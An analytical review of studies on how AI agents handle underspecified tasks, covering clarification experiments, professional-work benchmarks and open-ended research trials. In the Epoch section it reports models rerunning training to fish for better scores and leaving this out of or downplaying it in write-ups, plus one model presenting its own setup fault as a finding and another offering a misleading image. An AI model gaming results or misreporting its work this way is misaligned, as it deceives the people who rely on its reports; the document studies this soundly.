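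Success on incomplete requests also depended on the model and the harness. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, had the highest success rates on complete requests but came fourth and fifth out of five on incomplete ones. Switching from one harness to another raised a DeepSeek model's success rate on incomplete requests by 8.6 points and lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1. Results also varied between attempts. With an ambiguous goal, systems succeeded at least once in three attempts 39.7% of the time, but on all three only 10.8% of the time. One good result from an incomplete brief is therefore weak evidence that the brief was good enough.

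### Asking the right question in time

Earlier agents mostly did not ask for missing details. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou et al., 2025) tested coding agents on 500 reports of problems in real software. A language model summarised each report, leaving out details the agents would need. Agents worked from the full report, the summary alone, or the summary with instructions to question a simulated user. Questioning the user improved results by up to 74% over the summary alone. By questioning the user, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the score it got with the full report, while Llama 3.1 70B, an older open model, reached 54%.

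In a second experiment, the agents randomly received either the full report or the summary and could decide whether to ask questions. When the prompt invited questions about anything unclear, Claude Sonnet 4 asked questions about 56% of the summaries and 8% of the full reports. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, even when the prompt said its success depended on having every detail. Some later models ask far more often. Pu and colleagues told their agents that information might be missing. With that warning, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 97% of its MCP-Atlas runs, but Gemini 3 Flash never asked any on the code repairs.

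How much the missing information helps also depends on when it arrives. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ran agents on 84 of Pu and colleagues' variants and supplied the deleted information at a fixed point, without waiting for a question. On the MCP-Atlas tasks, agents with a missing goal passed 40% of the time if they never received it, 80% if they had it from the start, 78% if it arrived a tenth of the way through the work, and 50% if it arrived 30% of the way through. By 70% of the way through, the information no longer helped.

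The curve was flatter for missing inputs, such as which file to use. Agents passed 33% of the time without the information, 57% with it from the start, and 46% when it arrived a tenth of the way through. Gulati and colleagues conclude that this information stays useful until about halfway, but agents that received it halfway passed 36% of the time, only three points more than those that never did. In a separate set of office tasks, agents were left to ask for information themselves. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked halfway through, while Gemini 3 Flash did not ask.

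These curves matter for claim 2, that nobody can finish the specification before the work starts. If the missing goal becomes clear in the first few steps, the client loses little by starting without it. But the retail analyst learned what the question was only near the end, and an agent that had spent the same time on a price survey could have reused almost none of its work.

To train models to ask better questions, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) first removed different kinds of information from software problem reports and ran a coding agent on 700 of the shortened versions. The agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. Error messages and other direct evidence of the failure seemed to matter most, although the estimates for different kinds of information overlap. Questions that the full report could answer tended to be about something the user could see or do, such as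 a software version or the output of a test. The full report usually could not answer questions about a program's inner workings.

They then trained a small model to write questions for a separate coding agent, rewarding questions that were specific to the problem, asked for the kinds of information that mattered most, and could be answered from the full report but not the shortened one.

| Information given to the coding agent | Average number of questions | Problems solved |
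|---|---|---|
| Shortened report | 0 | 22.4% |
| Shortened report and answers to GPT-5's questions | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| Shortened report and answers to the trained model's questions | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| Full report | 0 | 41.6% |

Asking three questions recovered 14.4 of the 19.2 points lost to the shortening, or three quarters. When the model was trained without the reward for answerable questions, its questions raised success only to 24.4%, barely better than asking nothing, so extra questions do not make up for poor ones.

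The same reward would discourage some useful questions in a real enquiry, because a question counts as answerable only if the full report already contains the answer. In the retailer's case, "Has finance changed how it records sales?" would have earned nothing, since no version of the managing director's brief mentioned such a change.

Later work has further improved models' ability to decide whether to ask. A model trained with *CLEAT* (2026) asked before answering on 85.6% of the vague instructions in one test set, and correctly judged whether a question was necessary on 84% of all instructions, vague and complete. Getting the whole specification out of a client is harder. In *SWE-Clar* (2026), coding agents questioned a simulated client before building software from scratch. By the time they stopped asking, they had fully uncovered 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements on average, depending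 on the model, excluding those the client had only partly revealed.

### Recovering a specification and discovering one

In all of these experiments, a complete statement of the task existed before the agent began. Where agents could ask questions, a language model playing the user usually had the full statement. Pu and colleagues told their simulated user to supply only what the original task contained and, on the MCP-Atlas tasks, to answer any other question by saying that it was not sure or could not remember. *ReqElicitGym* (2026), which tests how well models interview clients, limits its simulated client to a list of requirements that its developers prepared beforehand.

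Researchers have a good reason for this restriction. *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark with similar limits, reports that the developers of an earlier benchmark inherited a simulated user and found errors in 40% to 47% of its conversations. If the simulated user invents a deadline, the agent may do the wrong job through no fault of its own.

The restriction also means that asking can only recover a specification that somebody already has. Suppose a researcher turned the retailer's case into one of these tests by starting with the complete statement "Compare this year's sales with last year's, after restating last year's appliance sales in the north as commission" and deleting the part about commission. A good agent would ask whether the two years used the same accounting basis, and the simulated managing director would read out the missing words. The real managing director would have said that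 the figures were fine and that competitors were undercutting the chain.

*Ambig-SWE*, by Vijayvargiya and colleagues, deliberately excluded bug reports that were vague from the start, although these would be closer to the retailer's problem. Nobody had a verified complete version of those reports, so the researchers could not have told whether an improvement came from supplying the missing information or from something else. The choice is sound, but it limits the design to problems that somebody has already worked out.

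Experiments that delete information from a task cover only what *When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (2026) calls knowable requirements, which a team can write down at the outset. The report separates these from discoverable requirements, which emerge from a running version. It describes a single, unusual software project, in which the developer, user and subject expert for a grading system were the same person. On the third day, this person had a feature that matched its specification exactly, but using it showed that it did not meet the need. Nobody had withheld information, and a perfect interviewer would have obtained only the faulty specification.

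The experiments are therefore mainly relevant to claim 1, that specifying a task fully takes a lot of effort. An incomplete statement often ruins the work, which gives the client a reason to put more work into the statement. But if a few good questions recover most of the loss, the client can begin with a short brief and supply the rest on request. This is less true of rules than of goals, because agents seldom ask about a rule that nobody has mentioned. A client who cares about what an agent may open or change still has to write those rules down.

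None of these experiments measured how long a person takes to write a full statement or answer questions, which is the time that claim 1 is about. Pu and colleagues came closest by telling Claude Sonnet 4.5 different things about its user. When told that the user was sitting beside it and waiting to help, the agent asked 266 questions over 300 runs. When told that the user was a busy executive, it asked 124 and kept about two thirds of the improvement. In both cases, the simulated user replied at once and lost no time to the interruptions.

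The design provides little evidence on claims 2 and 3. The researchers chose tasks that agents could do from a written statement, so the work didn't require discovering the goal along the way or drawing on anyone's unwritten knowledge. Success on such tasks doesn't show that an agent could have written the statement itself.

The agents found out some things themselves. Claude Sonnet 4 explored the code first and asked the user only about what it could not learn there. Agents working on Pu and colleagues' tasks could search folders for a missing file. The retail analyst searched the sales figures in a similar way, but did not know which fact was missing, and the client believed nothing was missing.

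Pu and colleagues plan to create gaps in the agent's working environment as well as in its instructions. A test of discovery could go further by giving the simulated client a mistaken belief and putting the evidence against it somewhere in the accounts. The agent would pass only if it found the evidence and told the client that the question was wrong. Trials that give agents an open question come closer to such a test, but their answer keys are less certain.

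## Benchmarks built from paid professional work

Researchers can grade an AI system more reliably on a job that a professional has already finished, because they can compare its attempt with work that somebody has accepted. Three benchmarks that draw on such jobs (GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and FrontierCode) now provide the best evidence on whether AI can carry out professional work once someone has scoped it. They provide much weaker evidence on whether AI can do the scoping, because professionals did most of it before the tests began.

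### Tasks written by experienced professionals

OpenAI's *GDPval* covers 44 well-paid occupations in which most tasks are not physical, including lawyers, nurses and film editors. The occupations come from the nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the 1,320 tasks, drawing on their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a legal brief or an engineering drawing.

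Experts reviewed each task in about five rounds, with revisions between them, and checked, among other things, that another professional could complete it. A request that made sense only to its author, or only after a day's investigation, would have been unlikely to pass.

OpenAI tested models on 220 of the tasks. Experts from the same occupation compared the AI's work with the professional's without knowing which was which. At the benchmark's launch in September 2025, they judged 47.6% of the work from Claude Opus 4.1, the strongest model tested, to be at least as good as the professional's. GPT-4o, released in spring 2024, had a win rate of 12.5%, and GPT-5 had a win rate of 39%. Much stronger models have since replaced all of these, so the scores are only a baseline.

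GPT-5's work was often still usable when it lost a comparison with the human version. OpenAI asked additional experts to review the tasks GPT-5 had lost, and they most often judged its work acceptable but weaker. They rated about 29% of it bad or catastrophic, and preferred 23% of it to the human version after all.

In the main test, the model could not revise its answer after feedback. OpenAI also wrote shorter prompts, 42% as long on average, to see how much the full context in each request mattered. These left out details such as where to find particular data in the reference files, how to approach the problem and detailed formatting instructions. GPT-5 did worse with the shorter prompts and struggled to work out the missing context. Some of its score on the full prompts was therefore due to scoping that the task writer had done. As in the experiments that delete information, though, a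 complete prompt existed first, so GPT-5 only had to recover decisions that someone had already made.

OpenAI acknowledges that finding out the context is often part of the job. GDPval leaves out tasks that depend heavily on tacit knowledge, proprietary software or communication between people. Its launch announcement, *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), gives the examples of a lawyer who may have to talk to a client before deciding that a legal brief is the right way to help, and of someone who revises a data analysis after spotting an anomaly, which is almost exactly what the retail analyst did.

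### Finished projects from freelancers

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) takes its tasks from the freelance market. The researchers, mostly from Scale AI and the non-profit Center for AI Safety, recruited 358 experienced freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork and collected 550 pieces of their past work, paying an average of $41 for each. After review, the benchmark has 240 projects, including some from other sources. The median project took a freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. Many projects involve animation, 3D modelling, graphic design, audio or architecture, and some involve data analysis or consulting.

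Each project consists of a brief, the input files and the freelancer's finished work. The AI agents received only the brief and the files, with instructions to create only the deliverables described and not to ask questions.

One client wanted two playful Halloween advertisements for Facebook that used supplied pictures of recipes and showed the name of the sale, the 20% discount and a coupon code. Somebody had already decided to hold a sale, how large the discount would be, where to advertise and what to write. The agent Manus did the rest well enough for the evaluators to accept its work. Another client wanted six furniture layouts for an apartment and detailed plans of one "final" layout. A designer might normally show the client all six before drawing the detailed plans, but the agent had to choose the final layout itself.

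Mazeika and colleagues first tried grading with rubrics, which list specific requirements for each project. They found that work could meet every requirement and still fall short of professional standards, particularly in design. They therefore asked three trained evaluators to study the brief, the files and the freelancer's version, then judge the AI's version as a whole. It passed if most of them thought it satisfied the brief as well as the freelancer's did and that a reasonable client would accept it.

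The trouble with the rubrics supports claim 1, that specifying a task fully takes a lot of work. Even with the finished product in front of them, researchers often could not list what made it good, and a client has the harder task of writing a brief before the work exists. The evaluators could still judge a result without a complete list, in only 11.4 minutes on average, but they had a finished human version to compare it with, which a real client would not have.

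The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but nearly all the early AI work failed, and two people who each accepted 2.5% of it at random would agree about 95% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues' own checks are better evidence that the grading was sound. They checked every result that the evaluators had accepted, then re-examined a random sample of 50 projects and found no good work that the evaluators had rejected. They expect agreement to fall, and checking to take longer, as the AI work improves.

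### From 2.5% to 41.3%

The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. When the benchmark launched in October 2025, Manus had the highest rate, at 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported in July 2026 that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, about twice the rate of the next best model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November 2026, while Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached about 21%.

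A rough calculation shows how this rise affects claim 1. Suppose a firm tries an agent on a job of median length, 11.5 hours, spends 11.4 minutes judging the result, and does the whole job itself if the result is not good enough. Before counting the time spent writing the brief, the firm saves on average the automation rate times 11.5 hours, minus the 11.4 minutes. It saves time overall only if writing the brief takes less than that.

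| Date | Best agent | Projects passed, of 240 | Automation rate | Longest brief-writing time that still pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 6 | 2.5% | 6 minutes |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 38 | 15.8% | 1 hour 38 minutes |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 99 | 41.3% | 4 hours 34 minutes |

The last figure is generous, because good work takes longer to check than a video that stops after eight seconds. But even if checking took two hours, the firm could still spend up to two and three-quarter hours writing the brief. At launch, almost any brief would have taken more time than the agent saved.

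The rise came partly from better models and partly from changes to the test setup. For the July tests, the Center for AI Safety allowed up to 24 hours per project, supplied more than 30 professional applications and raised the budget from $30 at launch to $50, or $150 for Fable 5. It also added a second agent that inspected the work as a demanding client would, and the first agent then revised it. This partly replaces the feedback a freelancer gets on a first draft. However, the second agent checked the work against the brief, so it could notice a missing file but would not know that the client disliked the style.

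Most of the early failures were in execution, not in understanding what the client needed. Evaluators criticised 45.6% of the first results for poor quality and 35.7% for being incomplete, and 17.6% had corrupted or unusable files. One agent delivered an 8-second video when the client had asked for 8 minutes. So neither the launch score nor its later rise is much evidence of how good AI is at discovery.

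In the July results, agents did not fail more often on projects that had taken people longer, whereas in GDPval the models' win rates were highest on tasks of under two hours and fell as tasks got longer. The Center for AI Safety observes that the models still could not transcribe music, which can be quick for a skilled person, but finished in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours. A long job can be easy to delegate if somebody has already decided what it should produce and the agent has the skills.

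Even with a clear brief, the work was still hard to check. In a bathroom design project, GPT-5.5 supplied a convincing picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude. A client who looked only at the picture would have been misled. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until its verdicts on earlier models matched those of human evaluators. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators had passed only 6.3%.

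### Discovery done before the test

The brief and input files for each project came from the freelancer who had done the job. When something was unclear or missing, the researchers asked the freelancer about it. They accepted a project only if the brief and files contained everything needed to complete it. Finally, they rewrote the briefs in a standard form, with a description of the work and lists of the materials and deliverables.

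A brief written after the job can include what the freelancer learned by doing it. For example, a designer who found out halfway through that the client needed the drawings in feet and inches could list that as a requirement, and the agent would know it from the start. The researchers limited this advantage by keeping the clients' original wording where they could. Many small freelance jobs probably also come with most decisions already made, because a $200 fee does not pay for much investigation.

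The retailer's report would have been hard to include. The managing director originally asked whether to cut prices, and if the researchers had kept that wording, the project would have been incomplete without the information from finance. They would have had to either add that information to the folder, which would have given away the discovery, or drop the project.

Mazeika and colleagues wanted projects that one freelancer could finish alone, without dealing with the client, so they avoided open-ended contracts, teamwork and jobs such as tutoring. Their benchmark covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, leaving out others including project management, product management, coaching and customer support. They note that even an AI that passed every project might do worse than people at the excluded work.

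Not all the exclusions made the test easier. Content writing was left out because AI could already do many such projects, and leaving it out lowers the score. Physical work and search-engine marketing, whose results take time to appear, were excluded for reasons unrelated to difficulty or discovery. The automation rate is therefore not an estimate of the share of all freelance work that AI can do, which could be higher or lower.

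Even with these limits, the benchmark is close to a direct test of claim 3, that the specification cannot be separated from the person who does the work. A freelancer handled each whole job and wrote it up, then an AI agent that had never dealt with the client worked from the documents alone. On 99 projects, Claude Fable 5.2 produced something at least as good as the freelancer had, so for those projects the brief and files contained everything that mattered from what the freelancer knew. The other 141 projects don't show that claim 3 is true, because an agent can also fail through lack of skill. The benchmark can't test claim 2, that nobody can finish the specification before the work starts, because these specifications were finished after the work ended.

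### Code that a maintainer would accept

Software projects have many standards that nobody writes into a particular request. The maintainers of an open-source project decide which proposed changes to merge into the code, and they may reject one that works. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI, found that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed a widely used coding benchmark. The AI agents dated from 2024 and 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to revise their work after feedback.

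FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, grades agents on whether a maintainer would merge their work. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 maintainers built tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. They also decided which criteria were blockers, and failing any blocker reduces the score to zero. The task descriptions are about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, an earlier benchmark. Agents also receive the project's general guidelines on testing and style, but they have to infer from the code much of what the maintainer wants.

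One ticket required adding a function that prints warnings and using it for every warning in the program. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and printed the other lines directly. The user would see the same text either way, but if a programmer later changed the function to send warnings somewhere else, only the first line would go there. This was a blocker under the maintainer's criteria, although the ticket did not mention multi-line warnings.

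Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced larger tasks and 43% more blockers. It also put more weight on thoroughness, for example by checking that an agent asked to fix a bug in one part of the code also fixes the same bug in a parallel part. Cognition contrasts this with a Terminal-Bench 4.0 task whose author specified which parts of a program to rebuild, which to leave out and how much faster the result had to be. When FrontierCode 2.0 appeared in October, Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score, 45.5%. Claude Fable 5.2 raised this to 49.1% in November, according to Anthropic.

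FrontierCode measures unstated standards well when an agent can learn them by reading the code. Cognition's checks for thoroughness cover only requirements that an agent could reasonably work out from the ticket and the rest of the program. Similarly, when OpenAI audited a different coding benchmark, it classed tasks as broken if hidden tests enforced requirements that the prompt left out and nobody could reasonably infer. Excluding such requirements is fair to the agents, but it also rules out problems like the retailer's, in which the missing fact was not in the material supplied.

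The maintainers had also already decided what to change. An agent that passes the warning task has understood how the project handles its code, but the task doesn't test whether the agent could have worked out that the project needed a new warning function, or that its users had a more serious problem.

The maintainers' work on the tasks is also relevant to the three claims. Forty hours is a long time to spend defining one change, although much of it probably went into making the tests hard to cheat and able to accept different valid solutions. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally accepted. Cognition says its reviews often found subtle problems in the original changes. If so, people who knew the code well had accepted changes without fully settling what a correct one would be, which is closer to claim 2 than to claim 1.

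### Whether clients need to scope less

The rise from 6 passed projects to 99 in about a year shows that clients can hand over a growing share of scoped work to AI. It is also evidence that people can divide at least some professional work into units with defined outcomes, which freelancers were selling long before AI could produce them.

The benchmarks give some support to a more ambitious reading, that clients also need to do less scoping than they thought. Evaluators of the freelance projects judged each result as a whole, so an agent could pass only by meeting a professional standard that the brief did not spell out. FrontierCode's agents work from short tickets, and Lu and colleagues think current models need far less guidance than earlier benchmarks gave them. Clients may be able to omit from a brief what any competent practitioner would know, as patients do when they see a doctor.

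But neither of these benchmarks compares a long brief with a short one for the same job, so a rising score could mean only that models are better at execution. GDPval made that comparison, but only with GPT-5. Repeating it with successive models would help separate the two explanations. If the loss from shortening the prompt shrinks as models improve, clients can scope less. If the loss stays the same while scores on the full prompts rise, scoping matters as much as before and will take up a larger share of the remaining human work.

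It is harder to leave a client's particular circumstances out of a task description than the standards of a trade. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the standard for employees on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group, even though Fable 5.2 had passed 41.3% of the freelance projects.

But the two kinds of knowledge are connected. The change in how the retailer recorded appliance sales was particular to that company, but any good analyst might habitually check for an accounting change after a sudden drop. A model with that habit could have found the answer if it had been able to contact the finance department. The freelance benchmark could not have rewarded the model for asking, because its instructions prohibited agents from asking questions.

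## Trials that give AI agents an open question

The benchmarks built from paid work compare each result with a finished human version, so someone has defined the job before the agent starts. In a few trials in 2026, researchers instead supplied a question, and the agent had to decide which experiments would answer it and when to stop. Most of these trials concern AI research, where the people running them can judge the results themselves.

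### Two unpublished papers

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) introduced shadow evaluation, in which researchers take the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, ask an agent to answer it, and have the paper's own authors grade the result as they would a conference submission. The agent cannot look up the findings, and the graders have already spent months on the question.

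Earlier projects had sent AI-written papers to ordinary blind review, which Kirgis and colleagues consider a weak test. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has twice had two committees assess the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and mention only the ones that are accepted.

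The trial used two papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2026. One was about whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The other was about TabPFN and similar models, which make predictions from tables of data such as clinical records. Their accuracy can fall without warning when new data differ from the examples they started with. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy drops but not when the data change harmlessly.

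The questions contained no hints about promising approaches, but they did set specific requirements. The one on personality listed three things to produce, including a test on some behaviour that the agent had not trained for directly. The one on TabPFN specified the alarm's inputs and output, and required a method that exploits something unique to these models. So people had already chosen the problem and some of the criteria for success. The agent had to choose the hypotheses, data and experiments, and judge how much evidence would convince a reader.

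For each paper, Claude Opus 4.8 worked in a harness called OpenClaw for up to six days, with $3,000 of model use, credit for renting processors and full access to the web. It could start subagents, copies of the model that each do one job. One subagent reviewed the drafts as a conference referee would, and the model could also send drafts to three outside AI review tools.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing because a system directory was missing. People stepped in only to patch a fault in OpenClaw, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable rewrite. Nine of the eleven coauthors who made a prediction had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. The graders thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early ideas.

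Both graders nevertheless rejected the papers.

| Criterion | Personality paper | TabPFN paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 | 1 |
| Grader's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

David Africa, who graded the personality paper, called the choice of experiments bizarre and found the prose so hedged that it obscured what the agent had done. Viet Nguyen, who graded the TabPFN paper, objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found them useless and concluded that no such signal could work. In Nguyen's own experience, the signals the agent tried do fail, so its individual results were probably right, but it concluded too much from them.

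### Five kinds of failure

Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and identified five recurring problems, starting with poor judgement about what publishable research requires. The personality agent picked five traits by hand (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical) and measured each mainly by counting words from a list typical of that trait. Because it had trained the model on text typical of the trait, a rise in those words proved little. Africa wanted a principled set of traits, such as the five that psychologists commonly use for people.

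The agents were also uncreative when a design ran into trouble. The reviewing subagent never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and the agents answered its criticism by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Africa observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" as the agent discarded each one. The AI reviews had raised many of the objections that the human graders later made, but they listed the most damaging ones among many minor ones. The agents gave them all similar weight and did not recognise which ones should have changed the project.

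The agents also did not start over. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within fourteen hours. With more than 100 hours left, it changed its aim and wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist, instead of looking for a seventh approach. It could have given the problem to a subagent that had not seen the failed attempts, but the agents rarely used subagents that way.

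The agents also managed their time and money badly. The personality agent planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five, when the first of its three methods showed some positive results. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. Both agents left more than half of the $3,000 unspent. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents misjudge what they can do in an hour because they learned from text written by people, who work more slowly.

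Finally, the agents drifted from their instructions. NeurIPS allows nine pages, and both papers ran to a tenth, so the conference would have rejected them without reading them. Each agent also had one paid credit for the strongest outside review tool, but only one agent used it. Unlike the other failures, these lapses didn't come from gaps in the brief, so they would have happened in a fully specified task too.

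In several of the other failures, the agents took a negative result at face value. They tested their ideas on small data sets that they had made up or picked by hand, and dropped an idea when it failed the test. A test that detects a real effect only a third of the time will discard two out of three good ideas. Because the agents began with their most ambitious hypothesis, they tended to lose the best idea first and settle on the weakest. When the molecular biologists whom Dunbar studied got a negative result, they usually suspected the method first and tried again.

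### A second model and the limits of the trial

To check whether OpenClaw had caused the problems, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN trial with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's harness for its own models. This agent made the opposite mistake with its budget. It spent the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had only a few hundred dollars left for writing the paper, with nearly 100 hours remaining. Unlike the first agent, which had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts, it found a real data set whose contents had shifted over time or place. But its experiments were again too small, and it made no original contribution.

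Claude Fable 5 did no better when Kirgis and colleagues asked it to improve the harness after some early pilot runs. It made sweeping changes based on a single run, much as the agents had done in their research.

The trial covers two papers and five runs, two of them pilots. The graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading, and they had already answered the question in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, which could have affected the design or the interpretation. They published the reviews so that others can judge, and the scores make it unlikely that a biased grader turned an acceptance into a rejection.

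A larger gap is that no person was given the same question and the same six days. The original authors took months. The trial therefore shows that the agents fell short of a finished conference paper, but not that a capable human contractor would have done better in that time. More time might not have helped the agents much, since they left some unused and the graders mainly criticized their choice of data and reasoning.

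In a remark he left out of the formal review, Africa said he thought the agent had missed the point of the original paper, which was to build a space of personalities that researchers could search when training future models. The question given to the agent did not mention this purpose, though the authors knew it and could have added it in a sentence. They had thought about the problem for months and were trying to write a fair brief, so the omission is a small example of claim 1, that specifying a task fully takes effort. It did not affect the score and would not explain the hand-picked traits.

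### Two tests at Epoch AI

Epoch AI tried the approach on its own staff's work, giving six models 11 tasks that ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the items on the rubrics that Epoch would apply to an employee (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch would be content to hand over a task if a model met every item. In an earlier trial by Epoch researcher Anson Ho, AI had failed every task.

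Epoch would have rejected or revised all of the work if a person had submitted it. A model can easily average 65% without producing any acceptable results. Suppose a task has ten rubric items and a model meets each of them 65% of the time, independently of the others. It will meet all ten in about 1% of attempts, compared with 60% if it meets each item 95% of the time. Scores can therefore rise for a long time before any task can be delegated, and then several tasks may become possible to delegate in quick succession.

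One task involved a pilot study, a small experiment to prepare for a larger one. GPT-6 Astra could suggest promising research directions, but when it ran the pilot, it set the token limit for the models under test too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

This closely resembles the retailer's problem, because a fault in the experiment looked like a weakness in the models. The retail analyst was suspicious of an odd figure and asked about it, whereas Astra accepted a 22% failure rate as a result. A reader of the finished report could easily have believed it. Astra needed no facts from outside the project to notice the fault, so a better brief would have helped only if its author had foreseen this mistake.

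The models generally did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than on tasks that required judgement or picking up a pattern from examples. Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch's graphic style and still produced a chart cluttered with too much information, while Epoch's designer drew a simple one. But Epoch removed a more basic chart task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Once somebody has decided what a chart should show, drawing it is a task that people can delegate.

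In its other test, Epoch asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to develop a new method of post-training, the stage that refines a model after it has learned from a large body of text (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. Epoch compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method invented by people, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

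On a generous assessment, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the starting method. But Sol's technique slowed training, and at similar training times the gain that Epoch considered legitimate was 15%. Sol also seems to have achieved its gain by copying older methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance at all. Both models repeated almost identical training runs to get a better score by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left its reruns out of its write-up.

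The target here was much clearer than in the shadow evaluations, since a method either matched SDPO's score or did not. Newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper still fell short of that score, as did Fable 5 when Epoch gave it the paper's text. Fable 5.1 began to implement SDPO but abandoned it after several disappointing experiments. These models did not have to discover what to build, so implementing a known idea was also a bottleneck. Fable 5's result may understate its ability, because Anthropic deliberately limited the model on frontier AI research. Kirgis and colleagues used Fable 5 to revise their harness but could not test it as the research agent.

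Radar Digital's *FrontierML*, a newer benchmark, covers a wider range of problems but allows less time for each. It reports that five models each attempted 25 research challenges from Synthetic Sciences, with 12 hours of access to powerful processors. The agents had to devise the experiments and the measures of success, and all five finished below the target.

### Targets fixed in advance

Claude Opus 4.8, the model behind the two rejected papers, did far better on research where people had already decided how to measure success. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes its work on ten known faults in language models, all with existing benchmarks. These included sycophancy, in which a model gives in to a user's mistaken belief, and jailbreaks, in which a disguised request gets a model to help with something harmful.

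For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, spent about half an hour applying it to a small model, and sent the result to a separate program for scoring. It could see what the other agents had tried and how they had scored. For each benchmark, the program calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

(score − starting score) ÷ (best possible score − starting score)

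It then combined three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies n numbers together and takes the nth root. A method that achieved 60% of the possible improvement on two benchmarks and nothing on a third would have an ordinary average of 40% but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent could not succeed by improving only the easiest measures. The program also rejected methods that damaged the model's general ability, and it kept another benchmark hidden from the agents.

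On the hidden benchmark, the agents' top-ranked method beat the untrained model for all ten faults. Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety and had up to eight hours each. The ideas covered seven of the faults. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours.

The comparison is biased in the agents' favour, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. There were only about four human ideas for each fault. If all the methods were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best of 150 would look about 2.6 standard deviations better than average, and the best of four about one. The hidden benchmark is better evidence that the improvements were real.

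Chen and colleagues then compared 30 runs that started from a human idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas made no difference. This counts against the view that agents always need an expert to give them a direction, at least when they can see from a score within the hour whether they are making progress.

The agents were no more adventurous here than in the shadow evaluations. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods they proposed were of one type, and for power seeking, 95% were. This lack of variety mattered little because they could improve a conventional method step by step and see the score rise, though it would have mattered more if a reviewer had asked for something original. A conference might well have rejected a paper on some of the winning methods, which an AI judge rated about as novel as the human ideas for both problems, at around 40 out of 100.

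People still did much of the scoping by choosing the faults and validating the benchmarks. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, their methods did not carry over to other tests, so a careless choice of benchmark would have produced a high score without making the model safer. Chen and colleagues say that the agents have nothing to work against when a new or rare fault has no benchmark.

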